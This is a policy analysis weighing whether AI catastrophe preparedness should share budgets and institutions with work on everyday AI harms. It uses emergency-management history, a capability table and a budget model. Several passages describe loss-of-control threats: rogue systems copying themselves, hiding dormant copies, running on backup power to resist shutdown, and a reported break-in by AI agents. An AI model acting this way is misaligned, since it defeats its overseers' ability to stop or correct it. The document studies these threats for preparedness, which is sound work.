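In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, arguing that it could burden companies and that it overlooked dangers from smaller models. Swoboda and colleagues cite this as evidence that catastrophe had not crowded out present harms, but it could also support the worry that attention to present harms dilutes attention to catastrophe. A year later Newsom signed a narrower law on catastrophic risk from frontier models, so the earlier bills on everyday harms had not prevented legislation on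 catastrophe.

A better test would show some people news about everyday AI harms and then ask them to divide a fixed budget between preventing those harms and preventing a catastrophe. The fixed budget would force them to make the choice that officials face and that existing surveys let people avoid.

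## Whether everyday AI harms and AI catastrophe need the same capacity

Someone who cares only about AI catastrophe might still gain from sharing a budget with people who work on everyday harms, if enough of the money went to inspectors, tests and legal powers that serve both purposes. Judging by published plans for AI emergencies, most of the tools for handling an incident would serve both. The tools for prevention overlap less. GAO found a similar pattern in 2005 when it compared terrorism with other disasters.

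### The case for a single system

A regulator investigating a chatbot that encourages users to harm themselves needs staff who can test the model, a right to see the company's records, quick reports of new incidents, and the power to make the company restrict the model. A regulator worried that a model could help someone make a biological weapon needs the same things. Two separate regulators would each have to build this capacity and would compete for the same experts.

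Reporting rules already cover more than one kind of harm. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) compares several of them. California gives large developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident. Under the EU's code of practice, companies have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. An office that can receive and sort such reports could handle smaller incidents too. But as The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, puts it, "reporting is not response". The United States has no federal plan for what to do when a system crosses a dangerous threshold.

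Frequent small incidents could also keep responders in practice. Jackson (2026) predicts a future of "normal AI accidents" in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND. The phrase adapts an idea from Charles Perrow, the sociologist who later criticised FEMA. He argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems because small failures combine in ways nobody can foresee. Jackson expects AI agents, which act with little supervision, to cause many more such accidents. Companies and governments would then regularly have reason to practise shutting down a faulty agent, running a service without AI and working out what went wrong.

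Jackson adds that many measures taken after September 11 proved useful against threats unrelated to terrorism, and expects preparations for AI accidents to help with other threats too. Jackson sets aside the most extreme scenarios, but thinks measures adopted for smaller incidents might have some value even in those. The paper therefore makes a good case for preparing for large accidents and a more tentative one for preparing for human extinction.

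Money spent on shared response capacity may also go further because so little of that capacity exists. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) found that companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and include little about how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would act together if prevention failed. Mengesha considers prevention the better investment against existential risk overall, but argues that the next dollar might do more good if spent on response.

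Work on everyday harms might even reduce the risk of catastrophe directly. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argued that present-day AI can act as a "risk factor", something that makes a catastrophe more likely or harder to deal with without being one itself. For example, rivalry over AI could lead governments to skip safety precautions and make them less willing to cooperate on other dangers. They did not estimate how much any of these pathways adds to the risk. The link to catastrophe is much easier to see for an arms race than for a biased hiring tool, so the argument supports work on some everyday harms more than others.

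Finally, a broad agenda might attract more money, and Price thought it might waste less than separate specialists would. Jackson presents resilience as a way for a country to get more out of AI than its rivals do. That argument could bring in new supporters, and officials who dislike safety rules might fund resilience for that reason. Neither Price nor Jackson measured how much a wider coalition would raise, and whether a combined campaign is worthwhile depends heavily on that amount.

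### Sorting twelve capabilities

Several groups have listed what governments would need in an AI emergency. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) works through three scenarios. In the first, a company loses control of an AI system that is speeding up AI research. In the second, a foreign government steals a powerful model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. In the third, people get around the safeguards on a publicly released model and use it to develop biological weapons. The ten resulting recommendations range from interviewing companies' staff to holding emergency drills.

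*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), covered only loss of control and found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, warned in September 2025 that the government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis. According to *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, Gevao's summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, the think tank wanted ministers to be able to demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to models.

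GAO's test of whether a capability had uses beyond terrorism also works for these lists. The table shows which of twelve capabilities proposed for AI emergencies would also help against everyday AI harms. Ten come from Wasil and colleagues or Somani and colleagues. The power to restrict a model comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and the removal of a rogue system's copies comes from Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026).

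The choice of capabilities and their classification are original to this exercise, and none of these authors has endorsed them. "Before" means a capability is used mainly before an incident, and "after" means it is used mainly once an incident has begun.

| Capability | Main use | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews with developers' staff | Before | Shared | Staff may know of any kind of danger |
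| Hotline for whistleblowers | Before | Shared | Can take reports of any harm |
| Auditors inside companies | Before | Shared | Can check child safety as well as weapons risks |
| Tests for signs of loss of control | Before | Specific | Look for abilities such as self-copying |
| Tracking of computing resources | Before | Specific | Many everyday harms need little computing power |
| Protection of model weights | Before | Specific | Ordinary criminals can use public models |
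| Red lines agreed between countries | Before | Specific | Cover only the gravest dangers |
| Mandatory incident reports | After | Shared | Can cover harms of any size |
| Emergency drills | After | Shared | Practise contacts and decisions used in any incident |
| Clear duties for each agency | After | Shared | Reduce confusion in any incident |
| Power to restrict a model | After | Shared | Works on a harmful chatbot too |
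| Removal of a rogue system's copies | After | Specific | Needed only if a system spreads by itself |

Seven of the twelve are shared, a smaller proportion than GAO's 30 of 36. The overlap is again greater after an incident (four of five) than before one (three of seven).

Some of these judgements could easily go the other way. Tests for deceptive behaviour might also catch a chatbot that misleads customers, and protecting a model's weights also protects the company from ordinary theft. If both counted as shared, the total would rise to nine. The total would fall to five if interviews had to concentrate on national security and the power to restrict a model applied only in a national emergency. In both cases the overlap would still be greater after an incident, but in the first case only slightly, at four out of five against five out of seven.

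The list has the same bias as GAO's because it starts from catastrophe. A consumer regulator would have included things like compensation for victims and checks on hiring software, which do little to prevent a catastrophe. Like GAO's count, this one leaves out cost, so a telephone hotline counts as much as protecting a model from a foreign intelligence service.

Money for catastrophe-specific work would not necessarily help against every catastrophe, either. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Not Just (Computer) Viruses* points out that all pandemic threats involve biological agents, whereas AI threats range from terrorists misusing a model to a system escaping control. Rules on publishing model weights might keep terrorists from getting a model that could help them build weapons, but they would not stop a company from losing control of a model it had kept private.

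### The same power, used on a harder target

The power to restrict a model counts as shared capacity because the same law could apply to a harmful chatbot and a rogue system, but enforcing a restriction would be very different in the two cases. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice, its developer can change the settings or withdraw it. A system that has escaped its developer's control might be running on someone else's computers, and the government would have to find it before restricting it.

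Cutting off the electricity is a much-discussed last resort for stopping a rogue AI. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could do this both quickly and legally. Backup generators or batteries might also keep the system running. In two recent events, data centres stayed on after losing their grid connection.

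In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, members of both parties in Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require leading AI companies to build a way to shut down their models and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it, according to *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* (Stan, 2026). In November, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released recommendations that combined several of the capabilities in the table. *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists independent testing, wider incident reporting and the authority to order an immediate shutdown. The state could also limit how far companies let AI models design their own successors, a measure aimed at catastrophe.

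Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objected that it was still unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would switch off and when it would be justified. Colgan and colleagues found that current proposals concentrate on who decides and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. A campaign about chatbots could help win the legal power to order a shutdown. It would be less likely to win funding for finding a rogue system's hardware or dealing with its backup power, because a chatbot regulator rarely needs to do either.

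### Partners outside AI policy

Some preparations for AI catastrophe have more in common with preparing for floods and epidemics than with regulating chatbots. Gruetzemacher recommends making supplies of food, medicine and electricity more resilient, so that people could survive if a government had to shut down networks or power stations to contain a rogue system. Leaders might also be more willing to order a shutdown if they knew the country could cope. These supplies would also help after an earthquake, but not with a biased hiring tool. Jackson notes that better defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism would help against natural diseases even if no such attack came.

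Part of the catastrophe agenda might therefore fit better with emergency managers and health departments than with AI regulators. State and local responders already know how to deal with fires and power cuts, but they would need help with problems specific to AI. Jackson compares an outage caused by a thunderstorm with one caused by AI. After the storm, crews clear trees and repair lines, but after the AI incident they may have to find and stop the faulty system and then clean up the power company's data.

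China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Separate guidelines for generative AI providers sort incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and divide the response into prevention, monitoring, rescue and recovery. Most of China's binding rules and technical standards for AI deal with everyday harms and security. One standard covers 31 risks, including discrimination and unfair commercial practices.

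Zhang and colleagues argue that regulators could extend this system to catastrophe because companies already have to assess their models before release and monitor them afterwards. But they also recommend that regulators start requiring tests for catastrophic risks. China's experience so far suggests that a system built for everyday harms can provide a foundation for work on catastrophe, but that it still needs additions specific to catastrophe.

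### A budget for two campaigns

A simple model with invented numbers shows when someone who cares only about catastrophe should prefer a broad campaign to a narrow one. The narrow campaign wins a budget of 100 and spends it all on catastrophe. The broad campaign wins 300 and spends 40 per cent of it on shared capacity, which is half as effective against catastrophe as the same money spent on catastrophe alone. A further share, *g*, goes to catastrophe alone, and the rest goes to everyday harms alone.

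The shared capacity costs 120 and is worth 60 against catastrophe. Adding the catastrophe-specific money gives the broad campaign's total value against catastrophe:

300 × (0.4 × 0.5 + *g*) = 300 × (0.2 + *g*)

| Share for catastrophe alone (*g*) | Value of shared capacity | Catastrophe-specific work | Total against catastrophe |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| 13.3% | 60 | 40 | 100 |
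| 15% | 60 | 45 | 105 |
| 16.7% | 60 | 50 | 110 |
| 20% | 60 | 60 | 120 |

At 10 per cent, the broad campaign does less against catastrophe than the narrow one, despite having three times the money. The two are equal at about 13 per cent, and at 20 per cent the broad campaign does clearly more.

Comparing the totals makes sense only if enough shared capacity can make up for missing specific work, and it may not. Half-finished protection for a model's weights may be worth very little, because a thief needs only one way in, and adding more hotlines would not fix that. Suppose that preventing a catastrophe requires at least 50 of catastrophe-specific work. The broad campaign then has to set aside about 17 per cent for it. At 15 per cent, its total is higher than the narrow campaign's, at 105 against 100, but it fails because it has only 45 of the specific work. Reporting only the campaign's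 total budget would hide this failure.

The result also depends on how useful the shared capacity is. The next table changes only that assumption.

| Worth of shared capacity against catastrophe | Share needed to match the narrow campaign | Share needed to match it and fund 50 of specific work |
|---:|---:|---:|
| One quarter | 23% | 23% |
| One half | 13% | 17% |
| Three quarters | 3% | 17% |

If regular practice makes shared staff much better at handling a catastrophe, the broad campaign can match the narrow one with hardly any catastrophe-specific money, though it still needs 17 per cent to pay for the minimum. If everyday cases keep those staff busy, it needs 23 per cent.

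The size of the coalition matters as much. A broad campaign that won 200 instead of 300 would need to reserve 30 per cent for the specific work to match the narrow campaign. If it won 500, its shared capacity alone would match the narrow campaign, but it would still have to reserve 10 per cent for the specific work.

The model leaves out two things that favour the broad campaign. If Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen are right, some of the money for everyday harms also reduces the risk of catastrophe. At *g* = 10 per cent, half of the broad budget, or 150, goes to everyday harms alone. If that money were worth even a tenth as much against catastrophe, it would add 15 and raise the total from 90 to 105. The broad campaign would then beat the narrow one, though it would still lack the minimum of specific work. The model also doesn't count the benefit of reducing everyday harms. Someone who cares about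 both kinds of harm could reasonably accept a smaller share for catastrophe.

### If recovery is impossible

The two agendas overlap most in response, but response is useless if nobody can recover from the event. Gruetzemacher distinguishes cases where regaining control of an AI system would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible. Plans for response and recovery help only in the first. Wasil and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about two of their scenarios. Nobody can take back a model's weights once they have spread, and in the loss-of-control scenario, they think the best time to intervene is before AI starts to accelerate its own development.

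Defenders of a broad agenda can reply that some shared capabilities work early enough to matter. In two of the three scenarios, the company's own staff are among the first to notice the danger, and they might tell an auditor who entered the company because of complaints about a chatbot. But the auditor would need to recognise the warning and know whom to call. Wasil and colleagues warn that a senior official might dismiss a report that AI was speeding up AI research because it does not sound dangerous.

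Preparation can also make some otherwise hopeless cases recoverable. Gruetzemacher suggests fitting power stations with physical shutdown controls that only people can operate, and requiring autonomous machines to have authorisation built into their hardware. Measures like these could make regaining control difficult instead of impossible, which is a good answer to anyone who thinks preparing for loss of control is pointless. These measures do less to support a shared agenda, since a regulator of everyday harms would have little reason to pay for either of them.

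The lack of a second chance is therefore a reason to set a minimum for prevention, as in the model, and to be wary of counting response capacity towards that minimum, but it does not rule out sharing a budget.

### Learning the wrong lessons

Practice on everyday incidents could also teach responders habits that make a catastrophe worse. Gruetzemacher separates accidents from cases where an AI system is working against human control. In an accident, an automatic circuit-breaker, like those that halt trading on stock exchanges, can stop the system, and people can restart it soon afterwards. A system working against human control might have left dormant copies of itself on other devices, and restarting the service before removing them could start the incident again.

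A company that deals with hundreds of ordinary failures will probably learn to restore service quickly, because its customers want that. The same habit could be disastrous against a hostile system. Quarantelli's warning about fire crews at chemical spills also applies here.

Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler made a related objection to Australia's plan to deal with AI incidents through its existing crisis arrangements. In Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, they argued that officials would probably fall back on the plan for cyberattacks, which covers events that affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data and systems. An AI model that teaches someone to make a biological weapon may not affect any of these. They argued that the cybersecurity minister would then lead the response with the wrong experts and "the wrong playbook".

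Grundy and Sadler proposed an AI crisis plan inside Australia's general emergency framework rather than a completely separate system. It would use the body that already coordinates the response to other emergencies. The plan would involve AI companies and data centre operators before a crisis and settle who could order a model's withdrawal. This is the all-hazards arrangement that Quarantelli recommended.

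Mengesha argues that such a plan should be made before an emergency. Other fields learned to coordinate by going through many emergencies, but this becomes unacceptable as the possible harm grows and the time to respond shrinks. Mengesha proposes a registry in which companies, infrastructure operators and agencies record what they would do in a given scenario, so that a public authority can look for gaps and conflicts between their plans in advance. One scenario might be a model that has copied itself outside its developer's computers but has not managed to improve itself, so that nobody can tell how dangerous it is.

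Drills on such scenarios could correct bad habits from everyday work, but they need funding and have to differ from the drills a consumer regulator would choose. The table lists drills as shared because the contacts and procedures are much the same, but a team could run a drill every month and never practise keeping a system switched off.

### When urgent cases take the staff

Everyday AI harms have victims who can complain and sue, and some incidents must be reported by a deadline. Tests for a danger that has never occurred can usually be put off another week. If the same people handle everyday harms and run these tests, they may keep postponing the tests, with no visible consequence until it is too late. FEMA's hurricane plan for New Orleans was repeatedly delayed and still unfinished when Katrina struck.

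How officials define an incident could make this worse. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, compares the problem with cybersecurity, where a company that defines an attack too narrowly will miss some attacks, and one that defines it too broadly will overload its security team with unnecessary work. An office that has to investigate every misleading chatbot answer might have more information than a specialist unit but less time to think about it.

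Sharing staff can help with the rarer threat as well. Nigeria's polio programme lent experts to the Ebola response in 2014, and an AI agency could similarly reassign staff who investigate chatbots to a catastrophe response. But that help would arrive only after the emergency had begun, so it would not replace the tests and inspections the agency had put off.

One answer is to share records, legal powers and reporting systems while keeping some specialists separate. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) recommends giving AI safety and security institutes formal crisis roles in advance. A specialist institute with such a role could receive reports of everyday incidents from regulators without having to investigate them all.

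A minister could still reassign the specialists, as the Department of Homeland Security did with FEMA staff despite the 2006 law. A published minimum number of specialists and a regular catastrophe drill would at least make their absence easier to notice.

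## How far the preparedness record applies to AI

Someone who wants to keep AI catastrophe apart from everyday AI harms could cite the preparedness record as a warning. The argument would run like this:

1. When US agencies put several threats on one agenda, some threats got less money or attention than their risk warranted.
2. Those threats got less because they shared the agenda.
3. The losers were rare catastrophes, and more frequent threats took their place.
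4. AI policy works enough like preparedness for the same thing to happen there.
5. AI catastrophe will therefore probably get less than it warrants if it shares an agenda with everyday AI harms.

Nobody seems to have published this argument. Georgetown Security Studies Review and Wasil and colleagues take pandemic preparedness and counter-terrorism as models for organising AI policy, but don't discuss neglect. According to RAND (2024), a 2022 act of Congress led the Department of Homeland Security and FEMA to have AI assessed alongside five other catastrophic threats, including asteroids. The essay *AI safety can't afford a second cause* warns against a broad agenda, but it uses climate change as its precedent and mainly criticises campaigners who also argue about unrelated politics, such as housing.

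Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) make the closest comparison in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They point out that the US planning scenarios' emphasis on terrorism skewed the list of capabilities that officials drew from them. They draw a lesson about choosing AI scenarios more carefully, but do not ask whether everyday harms would crowd out catastrophe. The inference from the preparedness record to a shared AI agenda is therefore this report's own, and none of these writers has endorsed it.

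### Did sharing an agenda cause the neglect?

The record supports the claim that some threats got too little support, most clearly in the cases of pandemic masks and the hurricane plan for New Orleans. It is much harder to show that sharing budgets and programs was the cause, because we would need to know what a neglected threat would have received on its own. The masks are the strongest evidence, since they had to compete with anthrax and smallpox products in the stockpile's regular budget. But Congress would also have had to renew a separate mask budget, after a pandemic that proved milder than many had feared. Terrorism grants had their own budget lines and still shrank. And FEMA left Louisiana's request for a hurricane plan unanswered in 2000, before terrorism dominated its agenda.

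### The rarer threat usually won

The claim that rare catastrophes lost is the weakest part of the argument.

| Case | Gained | Lost | Did the rarer threat gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMA in the 1980s | Nuclear war | Natural disasters | Yes |
| FEMA in the 1990s | Natural disasters | Terrorism, possibly | No |
| Grants to states, 2001–05 | Terrorism | Storms and floods, in share | Yes |
| The same grants, according to Carafano and Weitz | Ordinary emergencies | Catastrophes of all kinds | No |
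| National stockpile, 2010–19 | Anthrax and smallpox | Pandemic masks | Yes |

The case of masks doesn't support the worry about everyday harms either. Although a pandemic is itself a catastrophe, masks lost priority to threats that were rarer than flu pandemics.

The two cases that do support it are less certain. Terrorism may have received too little attention before September 11, but that is easier to say in hindsight. Carafano and Weitz made a reasonable case that Congress spread its grants too thinly to prepare for the largest disasters, though most of the money they criticised was for terrorism.

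Someone who works on discrimination or unsafe chatbots could therefore cite the same history as a reason to stay away from people who worry about catastrophe. The history supports only the weaker claim that one threat often takes a large share of a common agenda, and that its political support matters as well as its risk. Applying this claim to AI requires knowing which AI threat has that support.

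### A coalition seeking laws can lose a bill

FEMA and the stockpile had to work within budgets set by Congress, so money spent on anthrax vaccine could not be spent on masks. Campaigners on AI mostly want laws, and passing a law on chatbots does not rule out passing one on biological weapons. The two would still compete for legislators' limited time, but the greater danger for a coalition is that one partner rejects a deal another would have accepted.

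This may have happened in June 2026, when Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte presented a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have turned the most ambitious state rules on frontier AI into federal law and strengthened the government's AI testing centre. In exchange, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development. ArcaMax reported that the head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophe and loss of control but opposed it, partly because states already did more on child safety and consumer protection.

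Leicht argued in *The Flood* that the safety groups had allied themselves with unions, child safety campaigners and others who would never give up state laws in return for narrow rules on catastrophe. One leading safety group ran advertisements against Trahan that, by Leicht's account, ignored what the draft would have done for safety. This is the best evidence that work on everyday harms can hold back work on AI catastrophe.

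Refusing the June deal may have done little harm, however. Leicht thought the draft would probably have failed anyway. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged that overriding so many state laws made it harmful on balance. None of the three main proposals in December, one of them Trahan's, would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The refusal may prove wise, but only if one of the later bills passes.

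### Prevention without a record of losses

The preparedness agencies saved most by sharing their response work, whereas much of the work on AI catastrophe has to come before the event. To study how much preparation different AI emergencies would need, Mengesha and colleagues wrote scenarios for loss of control, concentration of power, and AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks, and rated 13 of the 65 government capabilities on their list. Existing institutions could handle part of the biological and cyber scenarios without special preparation, but were much less ready for loss of control. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no realistic substitute for any of the 12.

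The researchers did the ratings themselves, with at most two per capability, so the numbers are only illustrative. If the pattern holds, partial preparation helps less against loss of control than against a flood. A state with half the shelter beds it needs can still house half the people, whereas a government that can find a rogue system but can't contain it may achieve very little.

AI catastrophe also has no record of past losses, whereas hurricanes and flu pandemics have killed people often enough for officials to make rough estimates. Agencies have different rules for threats without such a record. According to Mengesha and colleagues, Britain's national security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have a yearly chance below about 1 in 100,000. Officials can therefore exclude a danger simply because they can't estimate it. American officials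 after 2001 instead planned around an attack's consequences, not its likelihood. AI catastrophe might be left out of planning under a rule like Britain's but could be the top priority under the American one.

The missing record also makes dilution hard to prove. Critics of the mask decision could point to past pandemics and the price of a mask. Anyone who argues that AI catastrophe gets too few resources has to rely on forecasts, and experts' forecasts differ by orders of magnitude.

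### Suppliers that create the risk

Emergent sold a vaccine against a danger it had not created, and it gained when the government took that danger seriously. AI companies can also sell defences, but they build the systems that may cause a catastrophe. They therefore have a commercial interest in government spending on defensive AI and in avoiding limits on building more powerful models.

*Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how companies might respond if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon. They could argue that the real danger had been the wrong people using AI, and that they should be allowed to "rush ahead" with an AI for defending against pandemics. Both work on misuse and the risk of losing control of AI would then increase.

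The companies have not behaved quite as this predicts. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI warned of serious risks in September 2026, as ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) reported, and some industry leaders called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Leicht also expects many employees of AI companies to grow rich when the companies go public and to give some of that money to safety campaigns. The vaccine market had no obvious equivalent. But the donations may have little effect. A campaign group spent heavily to elect a safety advocate in a New York congressional primary, but its opponents spent heavily against him and he lost.

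### If everyday harms take over

These differences allow two opposite predictions about a broad AI agenda. The first is that lawsuits, elections and jobs come to dominate it, and work on every kind of catastrophe shrinks. This is most likely if a few years pass without a dramatic incident while people keep losing jobs or suffering injuries they can sue over.

Voters gave politicians little reason to focus on AI catastrophe in mid-2026. In Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 29 per cent of voters named the cost of living as the country's biggest issue, 10 per cent jobs and the economy, and 1 per cent AI. A candidate who wanted to discuss AI would have done better to start with jobs. Congress had also acted first on an everyday harm. The only enacted law in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025) was the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing intimate images without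 consent, including AI fakes.

By autumn this prediction looked weaker. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the group behind the advertisements against Trahan, wrote to the Senate on September 16 with a broad alliance that included Consumer Reports and the children's media group Common Sense Media. They put catastrophe first, asking for binding safety standards and independent audits because of "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". They listed child chatbot rules among other measures that deserved attention, but not as part of the minimum they expected from a frontier AI law.

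California, New York and Illinois had also passed laws on frontier AI by October, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. In an AP-NORC poll reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many thought the same of protecting workers. But respondents could call both important, so the poll doesn't show which they would give up if they had to choose.

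### If security takes over

The other prediction is that a dramatic incident or a powerful security agency would turn the agenda towards cyberattacks and biological weapons. Spending on catastrophic risks would grow, but little of it would go to loss of control. This is closer to what happened after 2001.

Some of the conditions were already in place in 2026. Bullock traces a shift in the White House to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber abilities. Officials had dismissed national security worries about AI for months before that. In September the journalist Ken Klippenstein reported in *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?* (2026) that American intelligence agencies saw AI as magnifying existing threats. An agency with that view has good reason to work on hackers and terrorists, but much less reason to work on an AI system that acts against its developer. In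 a 2024 loss-of-control scenario by Wasil and colleagues, security officials know that AI could escape human control but rank this risk below misuse and competition with China.

Public opinion could have the same effect. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. 52 per cent were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent were more worried about autonomous AI agents.

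The online material for *If Anyone Builds It* expects even a clear AI disaster to point to dangers other than loss of control. It argues that a system able to defeat humanity would not leave people a chance to recover and learn, so any disaster that people survive will probably involve a weaker system, perhaps one used by a terrorist.

But the response to a shock does not always match its cause. The United States responded to the September 11 attacks partly by invading Iraq, which had no part in them. *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy* attributes the invasion to the strength of a faction that had wanted to remove Saddam Hussein for years, and suggests that an extreme case of AI misuse could likewise empower people who mainly fear an AI takeover. But the faction that wanted to remove Hussein already included the vice president and the defence secretary. People who fear a takeover had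 a weaker position inside the government in late 2026, when President Trump opposed slowing AI development because of competition with China.

### Which way the agenda leaned in late 2026

| Condition | Favours | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Victims who can sue | Everyday harms | Eight states sued OpenAI together in October |
| Voters worried about living costs and jobs | Everyday harms | Both far ahead of AI in June |
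| Security officials leading the work | Cyberattacks and weapons | White House shifted after Mythos |
| AI systems evading their developers | Loss of control | OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July |

By December, catastrophe was so prominent that everyday harms seemed unlikely to displace it soon. A shift towards security looked more likely in Washington, because cyberattacks and weapons fit the work of existing agencies and worry more people. The main reason to doubt this is the July break-in, which gave campaigners a real failure of control to cite. A White House body called the SI Force had also told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, and those auditors could look for signs of lost control as well as weapons risks.

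Support for work on AI catastrophe may also come to depend on one party. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with this worry rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. If Republicans came to see the work as a Democratic cause, it could lose its sponsors after one election.

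If a budget showed only total spending on catastrophe, readers could miss a shift towards security. Suppose an agency spends 40 on everyday harms and 60 on catastrophe, of which 40 goes to cyberattacks and weapons and 20 to loss of control. After an attack its budget doubles to 200, and all the new money goes to cyberattacks and weapons. The share for catastrophe rises from 60 to 80 per cent, while the share for loss of control falls from 20 to 10 per cent.
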